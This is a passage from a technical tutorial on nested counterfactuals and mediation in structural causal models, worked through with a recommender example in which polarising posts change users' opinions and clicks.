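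Now suppose π posts polarising content on heads and π′ does so on tails. On heads, users read a polarising post while holding the opinions a neutral one would have given them, and the average is 1 click. On tails, they read a neutral post while holding the opinions a polarising one would have given them, and the average is 1.2 clicks. The overall value is 1.1.

The two policies could also use separate coins, which we can model by including both coins in ε^D. Then the four combinations of posts are equally likely, and the value is (2.6 + 1 + 1.2 + 0)/4 = 1.2. In general, if q is the probability that both policies choose the polarising post, the value is 1.1 + 0.4q, and q can be anything from 0 to ½.

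This resembles the earlier problem with models A and B, which gave the same predictions for every experiment but different ones for individual users. Here, though, the designers may be able to resolve the problem because they wrote the program. If it uses a pseudorandom number generator, they can run the other policy with the same seed and see which posts it picks.

Researchers who estimate how a different policy would have performed often model each action as a function of the history so far and its own noise term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method of this kind that originated with Buesing and co-authors in 2019. Given a record of what happened, the method infers a probability distribution over all the noise terms, then holds that distribution fixed while a new policy runs. The noise is therefore the same under both policies, but researchers still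 have to specify how the new policy's actions depend on it.

Pearl turns a model's probabilities into deterministic functions by adding response variables, which serve the same purpose as Heckerman and Shachter's mapping variables. Beckers (2025) disputes this practice in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, arguing that the debate depends on whether these variables represent anything real. If the probabilistic model is already complete, he thinks, a variable's potential outcomes must be independent of one another.

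In the example of posts and opinions, we would get model B if we assumed independence. In that model, 42% of users are swayed because 70% would be moderate after a neutral post, 60% would hold strong opinions after a political one, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other three probabilities are calculated in the same way. For the two coin-tossing policies, assuming independence suggests separate coins and a value of 1.2.

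But the argument only applies if the model is complete, which is hard to believe of a two-variable model of people's opinions. The argument also seems wrong for a program with a pseudorandom generator, because the seed is a real cause that the probabilities leave out. Where the source of randomness is unknown, reporting the whole range from 1.1 to 1.3 would be better than picking a coin.

### Conditioning on what the agent observes

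Users can differ greatly in ways that an average over all of them doesn't show. To find the value for one decision context, we keep only the settings in which the agent observes that context, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and do the same two runs. Everitt and colleagues write the context as pa^D, the values of D's parents, so the quantity is 𝔼_π[U_{X_π′} | pa^D].

The recommender observes only T. Under π1, a susceptible user clicks 5 times, but would click only once with the opinion that π0 would have produced. Other users click once in either case. Susceptible users make up 40% of all users and would each click 4 fewer times, so they account for the entire average of 1.6 clicks per user that came from changing opinions.

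We didn't need to say whether T = 1 was a fact about the inner run or the outer run, because changing the policy can't change the observations. Each observation has an information link to D, so if it were also downstream of D, the graph would contain a cycle, which isn't allowed. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the same point about the smoking lesion problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which a lesion affects both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer. Intervening on whether a person smokes may change their risk of cancer, but it doesn't change whether they have the lesion.

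When we condition on a variable downstream of the decision, we have to say which run we mean. The users with polarised opinions are the susceptible ones under π1, and there are none under π0. If we select users by their opinions in the outer run, 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0} | O = 1] is 1. Selecting them by their opinions in the inner run would leave no users to average over.

The decision can also be informative. Suppose the two policies toss the same coin, and consider only users who got the polarising post from π. These users average 2.6 clicks in the nested counterfactual if π′ uses the coin in the same way as π, and 1 if π′ uses it in the opposite way. The users do not differ between the two cases, because the coin is private.

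When an agent's randomness isn't private, its choices can also reveal something about the rest of the world. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a casino that has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts each customer's choice from their mood, then sets the predicted machine to pay out 40% of the time, the next one up (0 follows 2) 60%, and the remaining one 20%. If so, customers win 40% of the time, whether they choose a machine themselves or an experimenter assigns one at random. These two win rates alone don't distinguish this casino from one that ignores mood.

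A customer who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. The customer's mood affects both the choice and the payouts, so the choice is evidence about how the other machines would have paid out.

### When the change comes before the decision

So far, the inner run has changed only the decision or the policy, but it can also change something the agent observes, or a cause of something it observes. U_{D_{X=0}} is the utility if the agent had acted as it would have acted had X been 0, while the rest of the world stayed as it was. In the inner run, we set X to 0, let the agent observe and decide, and record the decision. In the outer run, X takes its usual value, and we hold D at the recorded decision. Such quantities bear on whether the agent has a response incentive, which is a reason to respond to X.

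An example where X is T shows how this differs from setting X to 0. The policy that posts polarising content only for users who aren't susceptible has an expected utility of 0.6.

| Quantity under this policy | Susceptible users (40%) | Other users (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| U_{T=0} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U_{D_{T=0}} | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |

With U_{T=0}, every user becomes non-susceptible, reads a polarising post and clicks once. With U_{D_{T=0}}, the system chooses the post it would choose for a non-susceptible user, but 40% of users are still susceptible, as if somebody had given the system false profiles. The susceptible users get a polarising post and click five times.

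For a susceptible user, the decision context is now T = 0 in the inner run and T = 1 in the outer run. Conditioning on T = 1 must refer to the outer run, since T is never 1 in the inner run. The recorded decision is therefore a response to T = 0, a context this user never presented in the outer run.

Overlooking this can make a test useless. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The model doesn't see race, but race affects which high school an applicant attends. They test it with a definition of counterfactual fairness due to Kusner and co-authors: a policy is fair with respect to an attribute A if

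Pr_π(D_{a′} = d | pa^D, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every context that occurs with a. The terms to the right of the bar select applicants by their real school, gender and race. D_{a′} is the prediction that the same applicant would have received as a member of another race, and possibly as a pupil of another school. A programmer who kept the school fixed while computing D_{a′} would find that the prediction never changed, and every predictor without direct access to race would pass.

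If the policy is random, the private coin matters here too. Suppose the recommender tosses a fair coin and ignores T, and a susceptible user got the polarising post and clicked five times. If the policy is a function of T and the coin, and the coin is held fixed, the system would have chosen the same post had T been 0. The number of clicks therefore stays at five.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) follows Beckers in replacing the functions with conditional probabilities. If a variable's parents have their observed values, the variable is certain to repeat its own observed value; otherwise, the original probabilities apply. The idea is that we learn from an observation only what those particular causes led to on that occasion. Since T has changed, the system would choose again at random and the user would get a neutral post half the time,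 so the expected number of clicks would be 2.5 instead of 5. For a program that never reads T, 5 seems like the better answer. The case for 2.5 is stronger if nothing in the world corresponds to the coin.

### The general definition

Correa and colleagues define nested counterfactuals for any structural causal model, with or without decisions and utilities. They first allow interventions that replace a variable's function with another function of the exogenous variables. Let X̂ be such a function, giving a value of X for every setting ε of the exogenous variables. The derived model ℳ_X̂ is ℳ with X̂ in place of the function for X, and the potential response Y_X̂(ε) is the value of Y in ℳ_X̂ in setting ε. If X̂ is a constant x, the intervention is the standard do(X = x).

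An intervention on a variable is natural if the new function is itself a potential response of that variable. For example, Z_x(ε) is the value of Z in setting ε after do(X = x). It depends only on ε, so it can replace the function for Z. The potential response of Y in the resulting model is the nested counterfactual Y_{Z_x}.

A policy doesn't quite fit this definition because it takes observations as inputs as well as private randomness. But the observations are functions of ε that the policy can't affect, so we can substitute those functions into π′. This gives D_π′(ε), the decision π′ makes in each setting, as a function of ε alone.

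In the running example, O = T·D. Under π1, D is always 1 and T = ε^T, so O_π1(ε) = ε^T. To get U_{O_π1}, we replace O = T·D with O = ε^T and keep the other functions. Under π0, D = 0, and the utility is

U = D + 3·O·T + D·O = 3·ε^T·ε^T = 3ε^T.

The last step holds because ε^T is either 0 or 1. The average is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, as before. An analyst who draws the opinion separately in effect replaces one of the two copies of ε^T with an independent coin with the same bias, which turns 0.4 into 0.4 × 0.4.

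Under π0, O is 0 in every setting, so O_π0 is a constant function and U_{O_π0} is the same as U_{O=0}. The nested counterfactual that equals 1 is therefore an ordinary intervention in this example.

After the replacement O = ε^T, the variables T and O have the same random input. The derived model therefore doesn't satisfy Everitt and colleagues' definition, which requires each variable to have its own input. Correa and colleagues let variables share inputs. Sharing affects which independencies one can read off the graph. After an ordinary intervention on O, one deletes the arrows into O, and O is independent of T. Deleting the same arrows after a natural intervention would make T and O look independent in the graph, even though they are equal in every setting.

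Xia and colleagues give a recursive version of the definition, in which the function that replaces a variable can itself come from a nested counterfactual. For instance, U_{O_{D_{T=0}}} is the number of clicks if the user had the opinion that would have followed from the post the system would have chosen had T been 0. This takes three runs in the same setting. Take again the policy that posts polarising content only for users who aren't susceptible:

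1. Set T to 0 and record the post. It is polarising for everyone.
2. Restore T, hold D at the polarising post and record the opinion. Susceptible users become polarised, and the others don't.
3. Let the policy choose the post as usual, hold O at the recorded opinion and record the clicks.

In the last run, susceptible users get a neutral post and click 3 times, and the others get a polarising post and click once. The average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 clicks.

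## Identities that hold in every setting

Evaluating a nested counterfactual usually takes two runs of the model in every setting. But many nested counterfactuals equal a quantity that takes only one run per setting, often the ordinary expected utility of one of the two policies. Three rules about potential responses are enough to find most of these cases, usually from the graph alone.

### Three rules for potential responses

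Let Y_{x,z}(ε) be the value of Y in setting ε when we set X to x and the variables in Z to z. Z may be empty.

**Effectiveness.** X_{x,z}(ε) = x.

If we set a variable X to x, then X equals x whatever other variables we set, because the intervention by definition replaces the function for X with the constant x.

**Composition.** If X_z(ε) = x, then Y_{x,z}(ε) = Y_z(ε).

If X would be x after do(Z = z), then also setting X to x changes nothing. The models after do(Z = z) and do(Z = z, X = x) differ only in the function for X, and X equals x in both. We can check the other variables in order from causes to effects. Each has the same function and random input in both models, and its parents have the same values by the previous steps, so it has the same value too.

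When Z is empty, composition reduces to the rule that if X(ε) = x, then Y_x(ε) = Y(ε). Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, call this special case consistency, following Robins. In the running example under π1 (always polarising), a susceptible user has O = 1 and clicks five times, so setting O to 1 leaves the clicks at five. Any other user has O = 0 and clicks once, and setting O to 1 raises the clicks to two.

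**Causal irrelevance.** If every directed path from X to Y passes through Z, then Y_{x,z}(ε) = Y_z(ε).

When Z is empty, this means that X has no effect on Y if there is no directed path from X to Y. The proof uses the collection of variables containing Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids Z. X is not in this collection. Any parent of a variable in the collection is either in the collection or in Z, and we have fixed the values in Z. Working from causes to effects, we therefore find that every variable in the collection has the same value whether or not we set X. The proof doesn't require the new function for X to be a constant, so the result also holds when we replace one policy with another.

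The converse of causal irrelevance is false, because a directed path doesn't guarantee an effect. Suppose opinions came in three grades, a polarising post could move a user only from the lowest grade to the middle one, and clicks rose only at the highest grade. Then D would affect O and O would affect U, but D would have no effect on U through O. Galles and Pearl find that causal irrelevance obeys all the same axioms as the blocking of paths in a graph except transitivity, because effects can't always be joined end to end as directed paths can.

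### The axioms and their completeness

Effectiveness and composition hold in every structural causal model, while causal irrelevance depends on which arrows a particular graph lacks. Galles and Pearl reported in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) that effectiveness and composition are complete for models without feedback, meaning that every statement true in all such models follows from them.

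Halpern (2014), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, points out two limits to that result. It assumes a fixed causal order, with an axiom that later variables don't affect earlier ones. It also seems to use a language that has "and" but no "or" or "not", and such a language can't express composition. Halpern proves completeness without either limit. His system includes effectiveness, composition, ordinary logic, and axioms that each variable has exactly one value and that no chain of influence leads back to its start.

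Ruling out pairs of variables that affect each other doesn't rule out longer cycles. Halpern gives an example with three variables in a circle, where each is 2 if the one before it is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each variable affects the next one but not the one before it.

Having "or" in the language matters here because Halpern's formulas contain no nested counterfactuals. But U_{X_d}(ε) = u just means that, for some x, X_d(ε) = x and U_x(ε) = u. When X has finitely many values, we can write this as a finite list of cases joined by "or". The axioms therefore cover nested counterfactuals as well. (Adding up the probabilities of the settings in each case gives the unnesting theorem.)

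Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but finding it may take a long time. Halpern shows that deciding whether a statement holds in some model without feedback is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For queries about one decision, the short checklist below covers most of what is needed.

Models with feedback need another rule, which Galles and Pearl call reversibility. If setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y equals y without any intervention. In a model without feedback this follows from composition, because at most one of the two variables affects the other. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) adds the condition, missing from the earlier papers, that Y and W must be different variables. If they were the same, effectiveness would make both premises true for every y, and the rule would imply that Y has all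 its values at once.

Galles and Pearl illustrate a failure of reversibility with two players who each copy the other's behaviour, as in tit-for-tat. Forcing either player to cooperate makes the other cooperate, but without any intervention both may go on defecting. Galles and Pearl attribute the failure to a description that is too coarse, and reversibility holds again once the model includes the players' previous moves.

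Composition can also fail if we treat an arbitrary computer program as a causal model. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) uses a form of effectiveness as an axiom for simulation programs in general, but adds composition only for a restricted class. For example, a simulator might store a user's opinion in one variable that starts at 0, affects some early clicks, and ends at 1. Holding that variable at 1 throughout would change the early clicks, even though it would have ended at 1 anyway. Separate nodes for the opinion before and after the post avoid this problem.

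Some approaches don't derive these rules from functions. According to the 1998 paper, effectiveness and composition also hold in the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which evaluates a counterfactual in the closest possible worlds where its condition is true. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) builds an axiomatic theory of counterfactuals that doesn't require interventions. It starts from probabilities on a product of spaces, with one space for each world. Such a probability can relate the worlds in any way, so composition would presumably have to be an extra assumption, whereas in a structural causal model it can be proved because all the worlds share their functions and random inputs.

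### Reductions for one decision

Below, π is the policy in the outer run, π′ is the policy in the inner run, and U_π(ε) is the utility in ℳ_π in setting ε. For now, let U be the only utility node.

**The same policy in both runs.**

𝔼_π[U_{X_π}] = 𝔼_π[U].

This identity holds without any condition. In setting ε, X takes some value x in the inner run, which uses ℳ_π. The outer run uses the same model and setting, so X would equal x there even without the intervention. By composition, U_x(ε) = U_π(ε). This is why pairing π1 with itself had to give 2.6 earlier.

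**Holding the decision.**

𝔼_π[U_{D_π′}] = 𝔼_π′[U].

This identity also needs no condition. Let d be the decision that π′ makes in setting ε. The models ℳ_π and ℳ_π′ differ only in the function for D, and do(D = d) replaces that function in both, so the intervention makes them identical. In ℳ_π′ the decision is already d without the intervention, so composition gives U_d(ε) = U_π′(ε).

**A decision nested inside another variable.**

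U_{X_{D_π′}} = U_{X_π′}.

On the left side, we hold D at the decision π′ would make, record X, and then hold X at that value. The argument about holding the decision applies to X as well as U, so X_{D_π′}(ε) = X_π′(ε). Both sides therefore hold X at the same value in the outer run.

**No influence on X, or none from it.**

𝔼_π[U_{X_π′}] = 𝔼_π[U], if there is no directed path from D to X or none from X to U.

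If D has no directed path to X, then changing the policy can't change X, so X_π′(ε) = X_π(ε) and the result is the same as using one policy in both runs. If X has no directed path to U, then U_x(ε) = U_π(ε) for every x, so the value from the inner run doesn't affect U. Everitt and colleagues use the same argument, with a fixed decision d in place of π′, in their proof about instrumental control incentives.

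The reduction is only as reliable as the graph. The rival model of clicks has no arrow from O to the clicks, so the reduction gives 𝔼_π1[U′_{O_π0}] = 𝔼_π1[U′] = 2.6, while the original model gives 1.

**Full mediation.**

𝔼_π[U_{X_π′}] = 𝔼_π′[U], if X lies on every directed path from D to U.

Let x = X_π′(ε). Holding X at x in the outer run blocks every directed path from D to U. By causal irrelevance, U_x(ε) is the same in ℳ_π and ℳ_π′, which differ only in the policy for D. In ℳ_π′, X equals x even without intervention, so composition gives U_x(ε) = U_π′(ε).

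X and U may have common causes. In the recommender, T affects both the user's opinion and the clicks, but this is not a problem because T has the same value in both runs.

### When full mediation fails

In the running example, O is not on every directed path from D to U, because the post also affects clicks directly. Applying the full-mediation rule anyway would give

𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] = 𝔼_π1[U] = 2.6,

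but the true value is 1.2. In the outer run, users hold the opinions that π1 would have given them, but they still read the neutral posts that π0 chose. The rule wrongly adds the clicks that depend on reading a polarising post. With the policies swapped, it would give 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] = 𝔼_π0[U] = 0, and the true value is 1.

We can see the problem in the function for clicks. With O held at o,

U = D + 3·o·T + D·o,

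which still depends on D. Now suppose that we change the function for clicks to U = 3·O·T and remove the arrow from D to U. With O held at o, the number of clicks is 3·o·T, and D no longer matters.

In this variant, both sides of the rule are 1.2. Under π1, susceptible users become polarised and click three times, and the others don't click, so 𝔼_π1[U] = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. In the nested counterfactual, susceptible users read neutral posts but hold polarised opinions, so they also click three times. The nested counterfactual is 1.2 in the original model too, because the terms D and D·O are zero when the post is neutral. But 𝔼_π1[U] falls from 2.6 in the original model to 1.2 in the variant.

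### When X is a utility node

If U is the only utility node and we take X to be U, then

𝔼_π[U_{U_π′}] = 𝔼_π′[U].

The outer run holds U at the value it would have under π′, and by effectiveness that is the value we then record.

With several utility nodes, holding one of them changes only that node's own term in the total. No arrow leaves a utility node, so holding it can't affect anything else. If the total utility is 𝒰 = U^1 + … + U^n, where the superscripts number the nodes, then

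𝔼_π[𝒰_{U^i_π′}] = 𝔼_π′[U^i] + the sum of 𝔼_π[U^j] over every other node j.

Vassend's rule divided the recommender's clicks between two utility nodes, U^D = D + D·O and U^T = 3·O·T. Their expected values are as follows:

| Policy | U^D | U^T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0: never polarising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π1: always polarising | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Under π1, holding U^T at the value it would have under π0 gives a total utility of 1.4 + 0 = 1.4. The formula for a single utility would wrongly give 0 because it ignores the other utility node. The same mistake is possible with any X, because X fully mediates the total utility only if it lies on every directed path from D to every utility node.

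### A checklist for simplifying a query

Each step below preserves the value in every setting. The early steps need only the notation, the middle ones need the graph, and the last needs the functions. To evaluate 𝔼_π[U_{X_π′}]:

1. If there are several utility nodes, write the total as a sum and do the remaining steps for each node separately.
2. Replace X_{D_π′} with X_π′ wherever it occurs.
3. If X is the decision or the utility node itself, the answer is 𝔼_π′[U].
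4. If π′ and π are the same policy, if D has no directed path to X, or if X has none to U, the answer is 𝔼_π[U].
5. If every directed path from D to U passes through X, the answer is 𝔼_π′[U].
6. Otherwise, do the two runs.

"The same policy" in step 4 means the same function of the observations and the private coin, not just the same action probabilities.

When a query holds more than one variable fixed, we can sometimes simplify it with a lemma from Correa and colleagues based on causal irrelevance. We delete the arrows into all the held variables, then drop any held variable that no longer has a directed path to the outcome. For example, if clicks are 3·O·T and we hold both D and O, we can drop D. U_{D=0,O=1} and U_{D=1,O=1} are therefore the same variable, and the probability that they differ is zero.

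Park and Lee use equivalences like this to reduce the number of actions a learning agent has to try. If two interventions must have the same effect on the reward, the agent needs to try only one of them. Finding such pairs requires the causal graph but not the functions or the average rewards.

Composition also lets us drop a held variable if its value would be the same in the outer run. With several held variables, though, using the same policy in both runs doesn't guarantee this, because holding one variable can change another. In 𝔼_π1[U_{D=0,O_π1}], both the opinion and the outer run use π1, but if we held the post at neutral without holding O, the users' opinions would no longer be the ones π1 produces. Dropping O would give 0 instead of the correct value, 1.2.

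Here are three queries that end at different steps.

With clicks equal to 3·O·T, **𝔼_π0[U_{O_{D_π1}}]** simplifies to 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] by step 2. Steps 3 and 4 don't apply, since the two policies differ and a path runs from D through O to U. It is the only path from D to U, so step 5 gives 𝔼_π1[U] = 1.2. Computing the original expression directly would have taken three runs in each setting: one for the decision, one for the opinion and one for the clicks.

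In the original example, 𝔼_π1[U_{T_π0,O_π0}] holds both the user's susceptibility T and opinion O at the values they would have under π0. Neither D nor O has a directed path to T, so T would have the same value anyway. We can therefore drop T_π0 from the subscript, which leaves 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}]. Step 5 fails because the post has its own arrow to the clicks. The two runs give 1, as before.

**When clicks are divided between U^D and U^T, 𝔼_π0[𝒰_{O_π1}] is 1.2.** Every directed path from D to U^T passes through O, so step 5 gives 𝔼_π1[U^T] = 1.2. D has a direct arrow to U^D, so U^D must be computed with the two runs. The post in the outer run is neutral, so D + D·O is zero for every user and U^D adds nothing to the total. Using the full-mediation rule for U^D as well would add the 1.4 clicks it gets under π1 and give the incorrect answer of 2.6.

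### Why equality in every setting is stronger

Most of these reductions are written as equalities between averages, but their proofs show that the two sides are equal in every setting. The two sides therefore have the same distribution, including the same probability of no clicks, and they agree for any group of users. For example, when clicks equal 3·O·T, both sides of the full-mediation rule are 3 for susceptible users and 0 for the rest.

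We have to select the same settings on both sides, so a condition on anything downstream of the decision must refer to the same run on both sides.

If two variables are equal in every setting, we can also substitute one for the other inside a longer expression. Equal averages or equal distributions are not enough. For example, the two policies discussed earlier toss the same fair coin and use it in opposite ways. Each polarises 20% of users, so O_π and O_π′ have the same distribution, but replacing O_π with O_π′ changes the expected number of clicks from 1.3 to 1.1.

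Rules about single settings can also limit what averages are possible. Galles and Pearl use composition to show that

Pr(Y_{x,z} = y) ≥ Pr(Y_x = y, Z_x = z).

In any setting included on the right, Z would be z after we set X to x. Fixing Z at z as well changes nothing, so the left side includes that setting too. In the running example under π1, 60% of users keep a moderate opinion and click once, so at least 60% would click once if we held everyone's opinion at moderate. The true figure is 100%, but we need the function for clicks to know that.

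Another example from Galles and Pearl concerns experiments on rats. Suppose that diet has no effect on tumour growth while exercise is constant, and exercise has no effect while diet is constant. Can we conclude that changing the diet has no effect when the rats exercise as they please?

We can if "no effect" means no effect on any individual rat. Let Y be tumour growth, let x and x′ be two diets, and let w and w′ be the amounts of exercise that a given rat would take on each. Then

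Y_x(ε) = Y_{x,w}(ε) = Y_{x′,w}(ε) = Y_{x′,w′}(ε) = Y_{x′}(ε).

The outer two equalities follow from composition. The second uses the finding about diet, and the third uses the finding about exercise.

The conclusion can be false if "no effect" only means that the probability of a tumour stays the same. We can show this by applying to the rats a counterexample that Galles and Pearl use elsewhere in the paper. Suppose half the rats are naturally active and half are naturally lazy, and each exercises accordingly if left alone. A rat that exercises according to its nature gets a tumour only on a rich diet, and a rat forced to do the opposite gets one only on a plain diet. Experimenters who assign both diet and exercise at random will find tumours in half the rats under every combination. But if they let the rats exercise as they please, every rat on the rich diet gets a tumour and no rat on the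 plain diet does.

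## Identities for expected utility

A query that reaches the last step of the checklist has no shortcut, but we can still break it into simpler parts. One identity removes the nesting. Others split the difference between two policies' expected utilities into a part that runs through a chosen variable and a part that doesn't.

### The unnesting theorem

Correa and colleagues call their result the counterfactual unnesting theorem. They prove it for any number of variables, and with one variable X and a utility U it says that

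Pr_π(U_{X_π′} = u) = Σ_x Pr_π(U_x = u, X_π′ = x).

On the right, each x is an ordinary constant, and U_x and X_π′ refer to the same setting.

The left side is the total probability of the settings in which U_{X_π′}(ε) = u. To prove the identity, we group these settings by the value X takes in the inner run. Every setting falls into exactly one group, because X_π′(ε) has exactly one value. In the group for x, the outer run holds X at x, so U_{X_π′}(ε) = U_x(ε). The group therefore contains exactly the settings in which U_x(ε) = u and X_π′(ε) = x, and adding the probabilities of the groups gives the right side.

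The proof uses only the definition of a nested counterfactual, so the theorem holds for any graph and any distribution over settings. Multiplying both sides by u and adding over u gives the version for expectations:

𝔼_π[U_{X_π′}] = Σ_x Σ_u u·Pr_π(U_x = u, X_π′ = x) = Σ_x Pr(X_π′ = x)·𝔼_π[U_x | X_π′ = x].

The last sum leaves out any x that never occurs under π′.

In the running example, the sum for 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] has two terms. With probability 0.4, the user is susceptible and π1 would polarise them. A susceptible user with a polarised opinion clicks three times on a neutral post. With probability 0.6, π1 would leave the user moderate, and a moderate user doesn't click on a neutral post. The sum is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2, as before.

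Deeper nesting takes repeated use of the theorem. U_{O_{D_{T=0}}}, which earlier needed three runs, unnests to

Pr_π(U_{O_{D_{T=0}}} = u) = Σ_o Σ_d Pr_π(U_o = u, O_d = o, D_{T=0} = d).

Under the policy that posts polarising content only for users who aren't susceptible, D_{T=0} is always 1, so only the terms with d = 1 count. The term with o = 1 covers the susceptible users, who click three times, and the term with o = 0 covers the rest, who click once. That gives 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which agrees with the three runs.

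### When the joint probability splits into a product

Pr_π(U_x = u, X_π′ = x) can be replaced with Pr_π(U_x = u) × Pr(X_π′ = x), where each factor involves only one policy, if the two events are independent. In the running example they aren't. Under π0, U_{O=1} is 3T, and O_π1 is T, so both depend on whether the user is susceptible. For u = 3 and o = 1, the joint probability is 0.4, but the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because it treats the opinion as that of a different, independently drawn user.

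Once T is given, both quantities are constants, and constants are independent of each other. We can therefore split the probability for each kind of user separately and then average:

𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] = Σ_t Pr(T = t) Σ_o Pr(O_π1 = o | T = t)·𝔼_π0[U_o | T = t].

For T = 1 the inner sum is 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3, for T = 0 it is 0, and the average is again 1.2.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a general condition for the split to be valid when comparing two fixed decisions d and d*. It is valid given a set of variables W if W contains no descendants of D or O, and U_{d,o} is independent of O_{d*} given W. We can check this on the graph by deleting every arrow out of D and every arrow out of O, then seeing whether W d-separates O from U in what remains. In the recommender, the remaining arrows run from T to D, O and U. The only path between O and U is the fork through T, so W = {T}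 satisfies the condition.

If two policies share a coin, the coin is another common cause, so W has to include it as well as T. In the earlier example, where two policies toss the same fair coin and use it in opposite ways, the right answer was 1.1. Factoring the joint probability conditional on T alone gives 1.2, which is the value for separate coins.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose the recommender switches from π0 to π1. Expected clicks rise from 0 to 2.6, because users now read different posts and some of them end up with different opinions. Nested counterfactuals let us make one of these changes without the other:

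| | Opinions from π0 | Opinions from π1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from π0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Posts from π1 | 1 | 2.6 |

The entries 0 and 2.6 are ordinary expected utilities, since the same policy supplies both the posts and the opinions. Pearl compares the other entries with the starting point, and defines three effects. He states them for two values of a treatment, but they carry over directly to two policies:

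- **Total effect:** 𝔼_π1[U] − 𝔼_π0[U] = 2.6 − 0 = 2.6.
- **Natural direct effect:** 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] − 𝔼_π0[U] = 1 − 0 = 1.
- **Natural indirect effect:** 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] − 𝔼_π0[U] = 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The natural direct effect is the gain from changing the posts while every user keeps the opinion they would have had under π0. The natural indirect effect is the gain from changing the opinions while every user still reads neutral posts.

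Pearl applies the definitions to sex discrimination in hiring. An American court ruled in 1996 that the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. For male applicants, the direct effect is how much their hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is how much it would change if the men instead had the qualifications they would have had as women. Discrimination lawsuits are about the direct effect, so an employer could be innocent even if the indirect effect were large.

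Quantities like these can also guide policy. Pearl imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether a version that doesn't cause headaches would still be effective. Patients on that version would take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect. Setting aspirin to zero for everyone would not give this effect, because some people take aspirin for other reasons.

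### The missing 0.4

The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.2, which is 0.4 short of the total effect. The difference comes from the term D·O in U = D + 3·O·T + D·O, which gives an extra click when a user reads a polarising post and holds a polarised opinion. The direct effect leaves this term out because opinions are still moderate, and the indirect effect leaves it out because posts are still neutral.

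| Effect of changing π0 to π1 | Susceptible users (40%) | Other users (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |

The interaction row can be computed without looking at the function for clicks. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as a combination of four potential responses, which in the notation used here is

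𝔼_π1[U] − 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] − 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] + 𝔼_π0[U] = 2.6 − 1.2 − 1 + 0 = 0.4.

This measures how many more clicks the polarising post adds once opinions have changed too. Changing the posts adds 1.4 clicks with the opinions from π1, but only 1 with those from π0.

If we delete D·O, so that U = D + 3·O·T, then π1 gets 4 clicks from each susceptible user and 1 from anyone else, or 2.2 on average. The direct effect is still 1 and the indirect effect is still 1.2, so they now add up to the total effect. The product O·T doesn't prevent this, because T is the same under both policies. The two effects add up for every user if U is a sum of one term without O and another without D, because the effect of the post on clicks then doesn't depend on the opinion.

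In some cases the whole effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug works by activating proteins in the body and then attacking a disease together with them. The drug's direct effect is zero because it does nothing without the activated proteins, and its indirect effect is zero because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug.

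### An identity that always holds

There is a correct way to add the parts, whatever the function for U. Subtract 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] from the total effect and add it back:

𝔼_π1[U] − 𝔼_π0[U] = (𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] − 𝔼_π0[U]) − (𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] − 𝔼_π1[U]).

The first bracket is the natural direct effect of changing π0 to π1. The second is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from π1 to π0, because it keeps the posts from π1 and moves the opinions back to what they would have been under π0. So

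total effect = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change.

In the running example, this is 1 − (1 − 2.6) = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. Subtracting and adding 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] instead shows that the total effect is also the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change: 1.2 − (1.2 − 2.6) = 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6.

The table of posts and opinions has two routes from 0 to 2.6. Changing the posts first gives steps of 1 and then 1.6, while changing the opinions first gives steps of 1.2 and then 1.4. The interaction is included in the second step either way.

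This is why mediation researchers have more than one number for "the" indirect effect. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use names that James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced in 1992. A "pure" effect leaves out the interaction, and a "total" effect of the direct or indirect kind includes it:

| | Pure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 1.4 |
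| Indirect effect | 1.2 | 1.6 |

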